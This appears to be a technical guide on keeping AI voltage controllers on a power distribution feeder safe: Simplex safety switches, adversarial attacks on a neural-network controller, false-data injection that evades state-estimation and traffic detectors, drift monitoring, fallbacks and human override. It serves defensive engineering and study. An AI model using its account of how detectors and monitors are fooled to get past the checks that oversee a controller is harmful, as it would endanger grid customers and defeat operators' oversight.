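Suppose the voltage is 0.004 pu below its limit and rising by 0.0003 pu per second, and the control period is 10 seconds. From this rate alone, the module predicts a remaining distance of 0.001 pu. If the rate can itself increase by up to 0.00003 pu per second squared, λ is 0.00003 × 10² / 2, or 0.0015 pu. Subtracting λ from the predicted distance gives −0.0005 pu, so the module switches even though its best estimate is that the voltage would stay within the limit.

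Control returns to the AI when h is large enough that it should stay positive for several more periods at its present rate of change. This prevents rapid switching back and forth. Safety doesn't depend on this rule, because the module keeps checking every command from the AI.

### Results on a simulated microgrid

Damare and colleagues tested BC-Simplex on RTDS, a real-time power-grid simulator, using a simulated microgrid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. Safe operation meant keeping one component of the solar inverter's voltage within 3 per cent of 480 volts. The controller acted every 3.2 milliseconds, and each run lasted 10 seconds.

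They first compared the controllers over 100 runs in each configuration. The table gives the average time each controller took to bring the voltage within 1 volt of its target, and the average error after that.

| Configuration | Droop controller | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Solar, connected to the main grid | 102.3 ms, 0.42 V | 67.5 ms, 0.11 V |
| Solar and diesel, on its own | 108.8 ms, 0.51 V | 76.8 ms, 0.13 V |
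| Solar, diesel and battery, on its own | 115.7 ms, 0.58 V | 81.1 ms, 0.15 V |

The neural network was about 30 per cent faster than the droop controller, and its error was about a quarter as large. The decision module never had to intervene in these runs. However, the droop controller's error was tiny compared with the permitted 14.4 volts, so the network mostly improved on a controller that already worked well.

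To test the switch, Damare and colleagues replaced the network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the module switched at 492.1 volts on average, about three control periods (9 milliseconds) before the voltage would have crossed the 494.4-volt limit. A switching rule that waits this long restricts the AI very little.

They then attacked the network with an algorithm that searches for small input changes that make the network give a dangerous command. From 100,000 starting states, the algorithm found 8, 6 and 5 successful attacks in the three configurations. All 19 caused a voltage violation when the network ran alone, and none did with BC-Simplex. The baseline typically handed control back within 7 to 19 control periods.

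The result is promising, but Damare and colleagues do not say whether the decision module also received the altered inputs. If it didn't, the test covers only attacks that alter the AI's inputs alone, not a falsified sensor that feeds both the AI and the module.

### What the guarantee depends on

The proof applies to a mathematical model of the microgrid. The error bound λ covers the terms that the module leaves out of its prediction, but not differences between the model and the real equipment. Damare and colleagues compared their model with the more detailed RTDS simulation and found average voltage differences of 0.04 to 0.12 per cent, with a maximum of 0.21 per cent. The agreement is close, but they had built one model from the other, and a real microgrid could differ more.

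*A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2025), by the same group, addresses part of this problem. It extends the method to models that are only approximately right, provided that engineers can state how large the error may be. According to its abstract, the method still kept the simulated microgrids safe under attack and switched only a few control periods before a violation. A revision of the paper that Damare and five colleagues posted in November 2024 includes experiments on a complex model of a real microgrid. These experiments make the evidence more realistic, but a company would still need a trustworthy error bound for its own line.

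The 2025 extension also covers systems that switch between modes. In the 2022 experiments, the battery never switched between charging and discharging during a run. The example feeder's battery does both, and its transformer changes voltage in steps, so the original proof would not cover it.

Measurements are another weak point. Phan and colleagues assume that the controllers can access the system's full state, and note that reconstructing it from partial measurements is prone to error. The example feeder's limiter would have to estimate the voltage wherever the line has no meter and allow for error in those estimates. It would also need the kind of sensor checks that the next section covers.

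The baseline causes the most serious difficulty on the example feeder. The inverters' fixed voltage curve, the obvious choice, didn't always keep the voltage within the limits in the earlier comparison. The company would need a stronger baseline, such as one that also reduces the solar plants' active power when the voltage gets too high. It would then have to prove that this baseline keeps the voltage within the limits in the worst conditions the company expects.

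*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that allows the baseline to be another unproven controller. At each step, the baseline proposes a complete sequence of backup commands. The decision module accepts the sequence only if a simulation or a calculation of all reachable states shows that it keeps the system safe indefinitely. If the check fails or takes too long, the system follows the last sequence that passed. The method prevented collisions in simulations of robots and F-16 aircraft.

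The method still requires an accurate model and a final command that remains safe forever. No fixed reactive-power setting on a distribution line stays safe forever, because one that is safe at noon may be harmful at midnight. The method would therefore be hard to apply to the example feeder unless the final command disconnected the plants.

The Simplex idea has since spread to systems that contain language models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends using these models to help interpret data and prepare plans, but not to control equipment directly. A Simplex layer with a verified safe controller guards the system while it runs. The paper is a research agenda about vehicles, drones and robots and has no test results for power grids, but its division of work is consistent with CISA's advice on language models.

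### Training the AI to respect the limits

Engineers can also teach a controller to avoid unsafe commands. In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Damare and colleagues gave their network 100 points for keeping the voltage close to its target and took away 1,000 points whenever its command would have triggered a switch to the baseline. In all other cases, the penalty grew with the square of the voltage error.

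Designers can also choose whether to train the controller behind a filter. Phan and colleagues compared two approaches on a simulated inverted pendulum, a standard control problem of keeping a pole balanced. In one, a backup controller replaced each unsafe command during training, and the network learned only from the replacement. In the other, the network received a penalty for its own unsafe command. They trained each version for a million steps, then tested it from 1,000 starting positions without protection. The networks trained behind the filter gave an unsafe command in every test run, while the penalized networks never did.

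The filter had kept the consequences of bad decisions out of the network's training. A company that trains its controller in simulation should therefore record each blocked command as a failure. The pendulum is far simpler than a power line, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how often a controller trained with this penalty would make mistakes on the grid.

Damare and colleagues also retrained their network while the baseline was in control. The retrained network resisted all 19 attacks when the baseline stayed in control longer, but remained vulnerable to some of them when control returned to the network quickly. They tested it only on attacks it had already encountered, so the result does not show that it would resist new ones.

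On the example feeder, retraining during operation would conflict with TR 5469. The company could instead collect the blocked commands, retrain the controller offline and test the new version before installing it.

### What the limits cost in performance

A limiter that blocks every command is safe but useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove, in addition to safety, that the AI keeps full control if its commands are always recoverable and the other parts work ideally. Real limiters are less than ideal, so a company has to measure how often they intervene and what is lost when they do.

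In the filter example, the margin of 0.003 pu reduced the permitted change from 50 to 20 kvar. That is a large reduction near the limit, but the margin has no effect when the voltage is close to 1.00 pu, because the filter then passes the whole request. How much the margin restricts the AI overall therefore depends on how much time the line spends near its limits.

Switching to a baseline costs more because the AI loses control completely. The earlier comparison for the example feeder gave 9 hours a year outside the voltage limits with the learned controller, 12 with optimisation and 60 with the fixed curve. Suppose the company used the fixed curve as a temporary baseline, without claiming a safety proof for it. If the curve were in control for a fraction x of the year, and the violations were spread evenly, the total would be

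9 × (1 − x) + 60 × x hours

This reaches 12 hours when x is about 0.06. If the decision module prevented the AI from taking control for more than 6 per cent of the year, roughly 500 hours, the company would have done better with the optimiser. The true threshold is probably lower, because the module would tend to switch to the fixed curve when the voltage is near a limit, which is when the curve performs worst.

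## Monitoring the AI and switching to a fallback

A command limiter checks one setting at a time, so it can pass thousands of acceptable settings from a controller whose accuracy is slowly falling or whose voltage readings are wrong. Monitoring looks for these problems over seconds, days or months, and a fallback takes over when the company can no longer trust the AI. All figures for the example feeder in this section are illustrative.

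### Checking the readings

The simplest checks apply to any control system. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) lists four signs of poor data in a control room: a value outside its set range, a reading that has not updated in time, a number someone entered by hand to override the measurement, and data that are suspect for some other reason.

On the example feeder, the company might reject voltages outside 0.80 to 1.20 pu and readings more than 20 seconds old. Manually entered values need their own flag. If a technician enters 1.00 pu while repairing the far-end meter and forgets to remove it, the value passes both checks, and the controller will not respond however high the real voltage rises. A broken meter can also repeat its last value with a new timestamp on each message. Real voltages constantly vary a little, so the company can reject a meter's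 readings if the last digit has not changed for five minutes.

None of these checks would catch an attacker who subtracts 0.06 pu from a reading, because the result still looks plausible. The company has to compare the meter with other meters to find such errors.

Transmission control rooms do this with the state estimator in their energy management system. The estimator finds the condition of the network that best fits all the readings and calculates what each meter should show in that condition. The software reports bad data when

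‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ

where z is the set of readings, x̂ is the estimated condition and H is a matrix that converts a condition into expected readings. The left side, the residual, measures how far the readings are from the expected ones. Engineers choose how often they will accept a false alarm and calculate the threshold τ from that.

The feeder's three voltage meters are enough for a small version of this test. If the voltage changes evenly along the line, the middle meter should show the average of the other two.

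| Readings on the sunny afternoon | Substation | Middle | Far end | Middle minus average of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1.000 pu | 1.015 pu | 1.030 pu | 0 |
| Far-end reading falsified | 1.000 pu | 1.015 pu | 0.970 pu | 0.030 pu |
| Middle and far-end readings falsified together | 1.000 pu | 0.985 pu | 0.970 pu | 0 |

If each meter has a typical random error of 0.002 pu, readings with no other error differ by more than about 0.006 pu in only 1 per cent of checks, so the 0.030 pu difference in the second row is obvious. The third row passes the check perfectly, although its far-end reading is just as wrong.

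### Why coordinated false data pass the test

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this weakness is general. Suppose an attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any false change in the condition of the network. The estimate then moves by exactly c, and

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The residual stays the same because the false readings fit a possible state of the grid. In simulations of a standard 300-node network with 1,122 meters, the attacker usually had to falsify only 10 meters to put a chosen error into one estimated value. An attack is always possible when the attacker controls more meters than there are surplus measurements. The feeder has one surplus measurement because any two readings predict the third, so falsifying any two meters is enough.

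The attack is difficult in practice. Liu and colleagues point out that the attacker needs access to the meters or their data, as well as the current layout of the network, which changes often and is normally available only in control centres. The layout of a single distribution line is easier to work out. Liu and colleagues' proof uses a linear approximation of the grid, and false data built on it may fail against a more accurate model. However, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) show in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* that an attacker who has the more accurate model can evade the residual test under that model too.

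Monitoring network traffic does not fill the gap. Hoque and colleagues also tested a detector on real substation traffic. The detector used only information about the messages, not the values inside them. It caught 87 to 98 per cent of attacks that changed the pattern of communication, but only 11 to 35 per cent of those that altered values in otherwise normal messages.

A better defence is to have some readings that the attacker cannot change. In the simplified feeder example, protecting any two of the three meters would be enough, because a false value from the third would then stand out. The overvoltage relay would still work, since it has its own sensor.

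### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

Hoque and colleagues compared two more tests for detecting false data that does not change the residual. The first forecasts each new value and adds up the forecast errors. The second uses principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation in a data set, to identify which combinations of values occur in normal operation. It then measures how far the current combination is from those.

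Attacks on a simulated 118-node network introduced a false voltage angle in small steps. At 0.05 degrees per step, the distance test detected all 50 attacks. At 0.02 degrees per step, it detected 48 per cent. The forecast test detected only 14 per cent at that rate because its forecasts had adapted to the slow change. An attacker can still evade the distance test by changing several values together so that they resemble a normal pattern.

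The detector's calibration also depends on how many patterns it uses. Eight were enough to describe the network's 235 estimated values, but a common rule for choosing the number would have kept 165 and left the detector badly calibrated.

A company can use the same kind of test to detect when the AI is operating in conditions outside its training data. On the example feeder, strong sun and a far-end voltage below the substation voltage are each normal, but they should rarely occur together when the controller is absorbing little reactive power. The cause could be a false reading, or the company may have supplied the line from another substation during maintenance. Either way, the controller's training is a poor basis for its decisions. The test should compare present conditions with the controller's training data. If it used last month's data instead, it would soon treat a new condition as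 normal even though the controller had never been trained to handle it.

Some models can also return no answer. The attack detector that Hoque and colleagues built does this when its confidence is below a threshold, and leaves the case to a check of the physical measurements. This is useful, but it cannot replace the distance test, because a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

### Detecting drift with a cumulative sum

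A cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) detects gradual drift by adding up small excesses:

S = max(0, S_previous + x − μ − k)

Here x is today's error, μ is the normal error, and k is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from building up. The test raises an alarm when S reaches a limit h.

For the example feeder, let x be the daily average distance between the far-end voltage and its target. During the first months of operation, x averages 0.008 pu and typically varies by 0.002 pu from day to day. The company sets k to 0.001 pu and h to 0.010 pu. New rooftop solar panels then make the line harder to control.

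| Day | Average error (pu) | Error minus μ and k (pu) | S (pu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.010 (alarm) |

A simple daily limit of three times the normal variation would be 0.014 pu, and none of these days reaches it. With these settings, the test takes an average of about 10 days to detect a lasting increase of 0.002 pu and gives a false alarm about once every two and a half years on average. Both averages assume that the days are independent, which would not be true during a week of similar weather.

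The company should keep μ fixed until an engineer decides to change it. If the software recalculates μ every week, μ will shift with a slow drift and hide it, just as the forecasts shifted with the slow attack. Separate values for each season are reasonable because a sunny June would otherwise look like a fault.

A monitor that learns from data can also drift. Hoque and colleagues found that the attack detector scored 0.96 out of 1 when they mixed earlier and later data in training and testing, but 0.88 when they trained it on earlier data and tested it on later data. Four other types of model also did worse in the second test. The recordings covered only minutes, so they can't be used to estimate drift over months, but the result is a good reason to prefer fixed checks where they are adequate.

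### Comparing outputs with a simple baseline

The company can calculate what the inverters' fixed voltage curve would do and compare it with the AI's settings. The two will often differ, because the company chose the AI to do better than the curve. A difference in direction is more suspicious. For example, if the far end is at 1.04 pu and the curve would absorb reactive power, the AI should supply it only in unusual circumstances.

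This comparison fails when both calculations use the same false reading, so the curve should use the voltage the inverters measure at their own terminals.

The effect of each command is also worth checking. A change of 0.5 Mvar should move the far-end voltage by about 0.01 pu. If the voltage hardly moves, an inverter may not have responded to the command. If it moves by 0.02 pu, the line's voltage has probably become more sensitive to reactive power, and the safety filter's calculations are out of date.

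### The alarm failure of 14 August 2003

All of these checks depend on software that can stop working. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reconstructs the best-known example in the power industry, which involved no AI. The Ohio utility FirstEnergy lost its control-room alarms without noticing in the hours before a blackout on 14 August 2003, which hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people.

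| Time | Event | Why staff could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls while processing an event | A screen with no new alarms looks like a quiet afternoon |
| 14:41 | The main server fails and a backup takes over | The stalled alarm program moves to the backup unchanged |
| 14:54 | The backup fails | Paper charts keep scrolling, but the pens repeat the last valid value |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server | Diagnostics show every expected process running, though the alarms are still frozen |
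| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working | |

Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected. Neighbouring organisations phoned to warn the operators, who discounted the warnings because they trusted their own outdated information. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) also found that the operators took about an hour and a half to suspect the alarm software. Working alarms would not have prevented the line faults, which were caused by poor tree trimming, but would have given the operators time to respond.

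The rest of FirstEnergy's system was still collecting valid measurements for most of that time. The operators could have watched the network by searching through their displays if they had known they needed to. The alarm system could also have reported its own failure, but FirstEnergy had not set it up to do so.

A related problem left the analysis tools at MISO, the regional coordinator, effectively out of service from 12:15 until 16:04, about two minutes before the blackout began to spread. An analyst had switched off the state estimator's automatic trigger while fixing a fault and forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch. Missing data about another line then delayed the repair further.

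### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a signal that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is working. A watchdog is a separate timer that raises an alarm or starts the fallback when the signal stops. NERC's *TOP-010-1(i)* requires transmission operators and balancing authorities to have evidence of a monitor that alerts operators when their alarm software fails. According to the standard's technical rationale, the monitor must keep working when the alarm software stalls.

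A heartbeat that showed only that the server and its processes were running would have missed the 2003 failure, because they were all running after the restart while the alarms stayed frozen. The heartbeat should instead depend on finished work. On the example feeder, each new setting could carry the sequence number of the latest voltage reading the controller used. If settings keep arriving but this number stops rising, the controller is working from old data.

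To check that the controller's settings for the inverters make sense, the company could give it a stored set of test readings with a known correct answer once an hour. The limiter would have to identify the controller's answer as a test and stop it from reaching the inverters. The company could check the alarms with a test alarm that has to appear on the operator's screen.

The backup should start from a clean copy of the program and fresh readings, because copying the main computer's state may also copy the fault.

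### How many alarms are real

A monitor with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms when real faults are rare. The example feeder's controller makes 8,640 decisions a day, or 259,200 in 30 days. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them, it produces about 259 false alarms. Suppose that one real fault occurs in that time and the monitor has a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. The share of alarms that are real is then

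0.95 / (0.95 + 259) = 0.0037

or under 0.4 per cent. If an operator spends five minutes on each alarm, the monitor uses up almost 22 hours a month to find at most one fault. After a few weeks of this, people will probably stop looking. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 4 in a million decisions.

CISA and its partners advise companies to make the same calculation, comparing the expected false positives with the base rate of true ones. Published error rates first need to be converted into false alarms per day. In the 118-node test, the distance test raised a false alarm on about 1 per cent of normal runs, each 40 steps long. At one step every 10 seconds, a day contains 216 such runs, so even this low rate would mean two or three false alarms a day on the feeder.

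Automatic responses to false alarms also reduce the time the AI is in control. If each of the 259 false alarms switched the feeder to its fixed curve for half an hour, the curve would be in control for up to 130 hours, or 18 per cent of the month. That exceeds the break-even point of about 6 per cent given earlier for the comparison with an optimiser.

### Requiring several alarms in a row

One remedy is to respond only after three consecutive alarms. If the errors were independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row would be 0.001³, or one in a billion, and this would happen on the feeder about once in 320 years.

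Errors 10 seconds apart are rarely independent, because the same passing cloud or faulty meter affects several decisions. Suppose each false alarm has a 50 per cent chance of being followed by another at the next decision. The 259 false alarms then come in about 130 bursts, and about 32 of these last for at least three decisions. The company would have about 32 false responses a month instead of practically none.

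Hoque and colleagues had the same problem. Neighbouring half-second windows in their data were so similar that a model could be tested on near-copies of its training examples.

Waiting for the third alarm also delays the response by 20 seconds, and by then the voltage could already be past its limit, as in the earlier rate-limit example. Two alarms from tests that use different sensors are usually better evidence than three from one test. The company can also record a single weak alarm for an engineer to review and withdraw the AI automatically only when the signs are stronger.

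### Choosing the fallback

CISA and its partners call for failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. They leave the choice of fallback to the company, and every fallback is unsafe in some conditions.

| Fallback | Suitable for | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last safe setting | Gaps of a few seconds | Demand or solar output changes |
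| Local droop control | Long interruptions, including lost communications | The response is too strong for the line, or too few inverters are available |
| Fixed rule, such as zero reactive power or a timetable | Predictable conditions | The day differs from what the rule's designers expected |
| Manual operation | Slow decisions with reliable displays | Conditions change faster than a person can respond, or many sites need attention |

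Holding the last setting can push the voltage below its limit later, although it avoids any change at the moment of failure. On the sunny afternoon, the inverters absorb 2 Mvar at that setting, which lowers the far-end voltage by 0.04 pu. By evening, the voltage without any control might be 0.98 pu, and the old setting would lower it to 0.94 pu, below the limit. The 30-second expiry on the inverters' settings prevents this.

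Setting the reactive power to zero sounds neutral, but on the same afternoon it would let the voltage rise to 1.07 pu.

The inverters' fixed voltage curve is a form of droop control. If the four devices together absorb 0.4 Mvar for every 0.01 pu above 1.00 pu, the far end would settle at about 1.039 pu, within the limit and without any communication. However, if the line became twice as sensitive, a deviation of 0.01 pu would cause a correction of 0.016 pu. If the inverters responded immediately, each correction would be larger than the error, and the voltage would swing. Engineers can prevent this by slowing the response or by using a gentler curve, though a gentler curve leaves the voltage further from its target.

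The stronger baseline described earlier also reduces the solar plants' active power. This wastes some energy but still works when the inverters have no reactive power left.

Manual operation depends on skills that operators lose without practice. It also depends on measurements that do not come through the failed AI.

The fallback needs to run on a separate computer from the AI so that one computer failure does not stop both. In 2003, FirstEnergy's automatic generation control ran on the same two servers as its alarms and stopped when both servers failed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found no sign that this loss contributed to that year's blackout, but losing a voltage controller might contribute to one.

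An attacker may also target the fallback. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) cites earlier work on attacks that change inverters' voltage-control settings and disturb voltages across a network. If the AI's network connection also allows changes to the fallback curve, the attacker can corrupt the curve first and then force the feeder to switch to it.

### Triggers and timeouts

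CISA and its partners advise companies to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety limits. A Simplex decision module switches to the fallback when the next command could make the situation unrecoverable. The triggers below are based on other warning signs.

| Sign on the example feeder | Response |
|---|---|
| Readings more than 20 seconds old | Controller stops sending settings |
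| No valid setting for 30 seconds | Each inverter switches to its own curve |
| Middle meter differs from the average of the others by more than 0.015 pu | Switch to the curve and alert an operator |
| Limiter blocks five commands in 10 minutes | Switch to the curve and alert an operator |
| Settings change direction six times in five minutes | Switch to the curve and alert an operator |
| Conditions far from the training data | Halve the AI's permitted range, then switch if they last 10 minutes |
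| CUSUM alarm | Engineer reviews the controller within a day |

Each inverter needs its own timer. A central monitor cannot send a "switch to fallback" command over a link that has failed.

A timeout has to be long enough to tolerate ordinary message losses. If the link loses 1 per cent of messages at random, a timer that expires after one missed setting would do so about 86 times a day, while one that expires after three consecutive misses would do so about once in 116 days. Radio links tend to lose several messages together, though, so the company should measure real interruptions before relying on the 116-day figure.

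The timeout also has to be compatible with the delays of other equipment on the line. The substation transformer's delay and the inverters' timers are both 30 seconds. If a cloud clears just as the link fails, the transformer and inverters could lower the voltage at the same moment and overcorrect. Extending the transformer's delay to 60 seconds would give the inverters time to settle first.

### Transferring control and returning it

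The AI and the fallback may have different settings at the moment of transfer. On the sunny afternoon, the AI absorbs 2 Mvar and holds the far end at 1.03 pu, but the fallback curve specifies only 1.2 Mvar at that voltage. An immediate switch would make the voltage jump to about 1.046 pu before it settled near 1.039 pu.

To avoid a sudden jump, the fallback starts from the present output and moves gradually towards its own target. If each device changes by at most 0.1 Mvar every 10 seconds, the feeder reaches its new level in about 20 seconds.

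A gradual transfer is wrong when the AI's current output is dangerous. If an attacker made the devices supply 2 Mvar, a transfer at the same rate would take about 90 seconds to undo this, and the overvoltage relay would disconnect the solar plants long before then. The company therefore needs a gradual transfer for lost messages and doubtful conditions, and an immediate one for harmful output.

Only one controller may be in charge at a time. After the switch to the fallback, the inverters should ignore any AI settings still waiting in the network, even if they have a valid signature.

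Returning control to the AI too early can make the feeder alternate between the AI and the curve. The company could require 30 minutes of good readings before the return. During that time, the AI would calculate settings without applying them, and all of them would have to pass the limiter's checks. Control can return automatically after a brief communication failure, but after a suspected attack, a sensor conflict or a drift alarm, a person should find the cause first. If the AI is withdrawn a second time on the same day, its return should also require a person's approval, because the original fault may still be present.

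Restarting the software does not prove that it works, as FirstEnergy's staff discovered. Before returning control, the company should run the test with the known answer and confirm with the control room that the displays and alarms respond. The screen should also always show whether the AI, the curve or a person is in control, so staff don't have to remember what a colleague switched off.

### When many sites withdraw their AI at once

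Many feeders switching to their fallbacks at once can cause problems on the wider grid, even if each transfer is smooth. A faulty update, an expired certificate, a failed time source or weather that none of the models were trained to handle could trigger such a simultaneous switch.

On the sunny afternoon, switching from the AI to the fallback curve reduces the reactive power that one feeder absorbs by about 0.44 Mvar. If the company has 1,000 such feeders and they all switch together, the total is 440 Mvar, more than most single generators can supply or absorb, and the voltage on the transmission network would rise within half a minute. If the fallback were zero reactive power, the total change would be 2,000 Mvar.

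The company can choose a fallback curve that stays close to the AI's usual output, which makes the combined change smaller, and let each site move to it at a slightly different speed. It cannot stagger the switch by holding old settings for longer, because these become unsafe. The return to AI control is easier to spread out because it is not urgent. At 10 feeders a minute, returning 1,000 feeders would take 100 minutes.

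Sites that keep their AI running may also face grid conditions that they were never tested under. Belter and Głąbowski warn that in telecommunications networks, a change in operating conditions can invalidate the assumptions behind a decision that was acceptable when evaluated. The company should therefore simulate withdrawing half of its controllers and all of them, and agree with the transmission operator on how large a sudden change the grid can take. Operators should receive one alarm that summarises the event, because 1,000 separate alarms would hide everything else.

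### What the logs have to contain

CISA and its partners recommend logging the AI's inputs and outputs with their times. To reconstruct one decision on the example feeder, an investigator would need more than that:

- the readings exactly as the controller received them, with their ages and quality flags
- the version of the model and its settings, and any internal memory it carried over from earlier decisions
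- the setting it requested, what the limiter did with it and why
- the setting that each inverter applied, and the voltage that followed
- which controller was in charge, with every alarm, threshold change and operator action

At about 2 kilobytes per decision, this amounts to 17 megabytes a day, or roughly 6 gigabytes a year. That is small enough to store every decision, including the ones that looked normal at the time.

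The company can test the log by feeding a day's recorded inputs into the stored version of the model. If the model does not produce the recorded outputs, the log is missing something. This test may not work for a language model, whose answers can vary, so the company has to save each complete answer along with the text and documents the model received. Even an exact replay may not explain why the AI produced those outputs.

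The log also needs to keep working during the failures it records. FirstEnergy's logging software stopped when its alarms did, which left a gap in the record investigators needed. One operator's manual log mentioned the loss of alarms at 14:14, but investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote the entry then or later. Each entry should therefore have two automatic timestamps, one for the event and one for when the entry was written, and the AI should not have permission to change either.

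## Human approval and override

Several of the triggers in the previous section alert an operator, who then has to find the cause before the AI returns to service. Companies also rely on people earlier, to approve the AI's commands or stop a bad one. This works only if the person has enough time, sees information that does not come from the AI, and is willing to disagree with the AI.

### Approval, veto and override

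With approval before action, the AI prepares a command and nothing happens until a person accepts it. With a veto, the AI announces a command and carries it out after a set delay unless someone objects. With override, the AI acts at once, and a person can then reverse the action or switch the AI off.

| Arrangement | If nobody responds | Works when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The AI does nothing | Decisions are few and waiting is safe | People may accept without checking |
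| Veto | The command goes ahead | The delay is long enough for a check | Silence may mean that nobody looked |
| Override | The command stays in force | Harm builds slowly and is reversible | Harm may start before anyone notices |

Human approval is the safest choice only if the action can be delayed. A request for maintenance tomorrow can wait an hour in a queue, but an overloaded line stays overloaded while a request to relieve it goes unanswered.

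An operator's override can't fully undo some AI actions. If an AI wrongly disconnects a hospital's supply, an operator can reconnect it within minutes, but the hospital will have lost power in the meantime.

### The time a person needs and the time the grid allows

A person can prevent harm only if

time to notice + understand + decide + act < time until harm

where acting includes the time the equipment takes to respond. The left side is easy to underestimate because people often count only the last two parts.

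Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, describe a task based on contingency analysis, in which software predicts the effect of losing a single piece of equipment. The operations manual in their experiment allows 15 minutes to correct a predicted voltage below 0.92 pu and 30 minutes for one above 1.10 pu. In their worked example, the loss of one line would drop the voltage to 0.80 pu. The operator looks for a nearby device that can raise the voltage, then for a generator to start, and cuts off some customers if neither is enough.

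The table compares this task with the earlier rate-limit example, in which a faulty controller pushes the feeder's voltage past 1.05 pu in 20 seconds. All the figures except the 15-minute limit are illustrative.

| Step | Predicted low voltage | Rising voltage on the example feeder |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 minute | 10 seconds |
| Understand | 4 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Decide | 3 minutes | 10 seconds |
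| Act | 4 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Total | 12 minutes | 45 seconds |
| Time available | 15 minutes | 20 seconds |

In the slower task, the operator has three minutes to spare. A second violation at the same time would use up that margin unless one action corrected both.

An operator who approves an AI's plan without understanding the situation or deciding what to do hasn't checked the plan. If checking takes four minutes, an AI that proposes a plan immediately saves three of the seven minutes that understanding and deciding would otherwise take.

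On the feeder, the operator is 25 seconds late even when already looking at the right screen. By then the voltage would be about 1.07 pu, and the overvoltage relay should already have disconnected the solar plants. A veto would not help either, because the limiter rejects settings more than 10 seconds old and would reject every setting if each were delayed long enough for a person to check it.

Approving every setting is even less realistic. At 20 seconds each, 8,640 approvals a day would take 48 hours of work. The company could hire enough people to click "accept", but it would get a record of approvals without any real check of the settings.

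### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid even when other available information contradicts it. It leads people to miss a problem because the aid did not report it, or to take a wrong action because the aid recommended it.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which students performed a simplified flight task, some of them with a computer that monitored the gauges and prompted them to respond. Students using the computer missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed about 3 per cent.

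Experts are also vulnerable to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from about 82 per cent to 45 per cent. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists would be a weak safeguard against a wrong suggestion.

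Neither task closely resembles grid control, and the wider research has similar limits. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, found that about a third of the studies it covered used simulated AI. It also warns that lay participants and paid online workers may not represent the people who would use a system. The error rates above are still good evidence that automation bias exists and can be large, but a power company cannot use them directly in a risk calculation.

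### Loss of manual skill

People who seldom do a task by hand may be unable to take it over when the AI fails. CISA and its partners identify this loss of skill as a risk, along with operators misinterpreting AI output they weren't trained to read.

How well people retain a manual skill depends on the type of skill. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still handle the aircraft mostly well, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without a map display. Opening a breaker is easy for a grid operator, and the skill most at risk is probably working out which breaker to open.

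A more recent warning comes from *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), a study of experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. Some months afterwards, the figure for colonoscopies without AI was 22.4 per cent. This was a before-and-after comparison, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

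### Studies with grid operators

Wenskovitch and colleagues' experiment is one of the few designed around a real control-room task. It tested ACAT, a neural-network assistant that recommends ways to resolve contingency violations, in a replica control room at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) with a simulated 118-node network. The pilot had one participant.

That participant solved seven scenarios (three easy, three medium and one hard) both with and without the assistant. The researchers recorded the time taken, the size of the changes made to the grid and any remaining violations. They measured mental workload with a questionnaire and a chest sensor that tracked the interval between heartbeats, which varies less under heavy mental work. After each scenario, the participant rated their trust in the assistant or, in the runs without it, in the written procedures.

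The pilot had only one participant, so it cannot establish an error rate for operators in general. The participant also saw every scenario twice, though never on the same day, and may have remembered some solutions. The pilot is more useful as a template because it measures both what happens to the grid and what the operator thinks of the tool, and these can differ.

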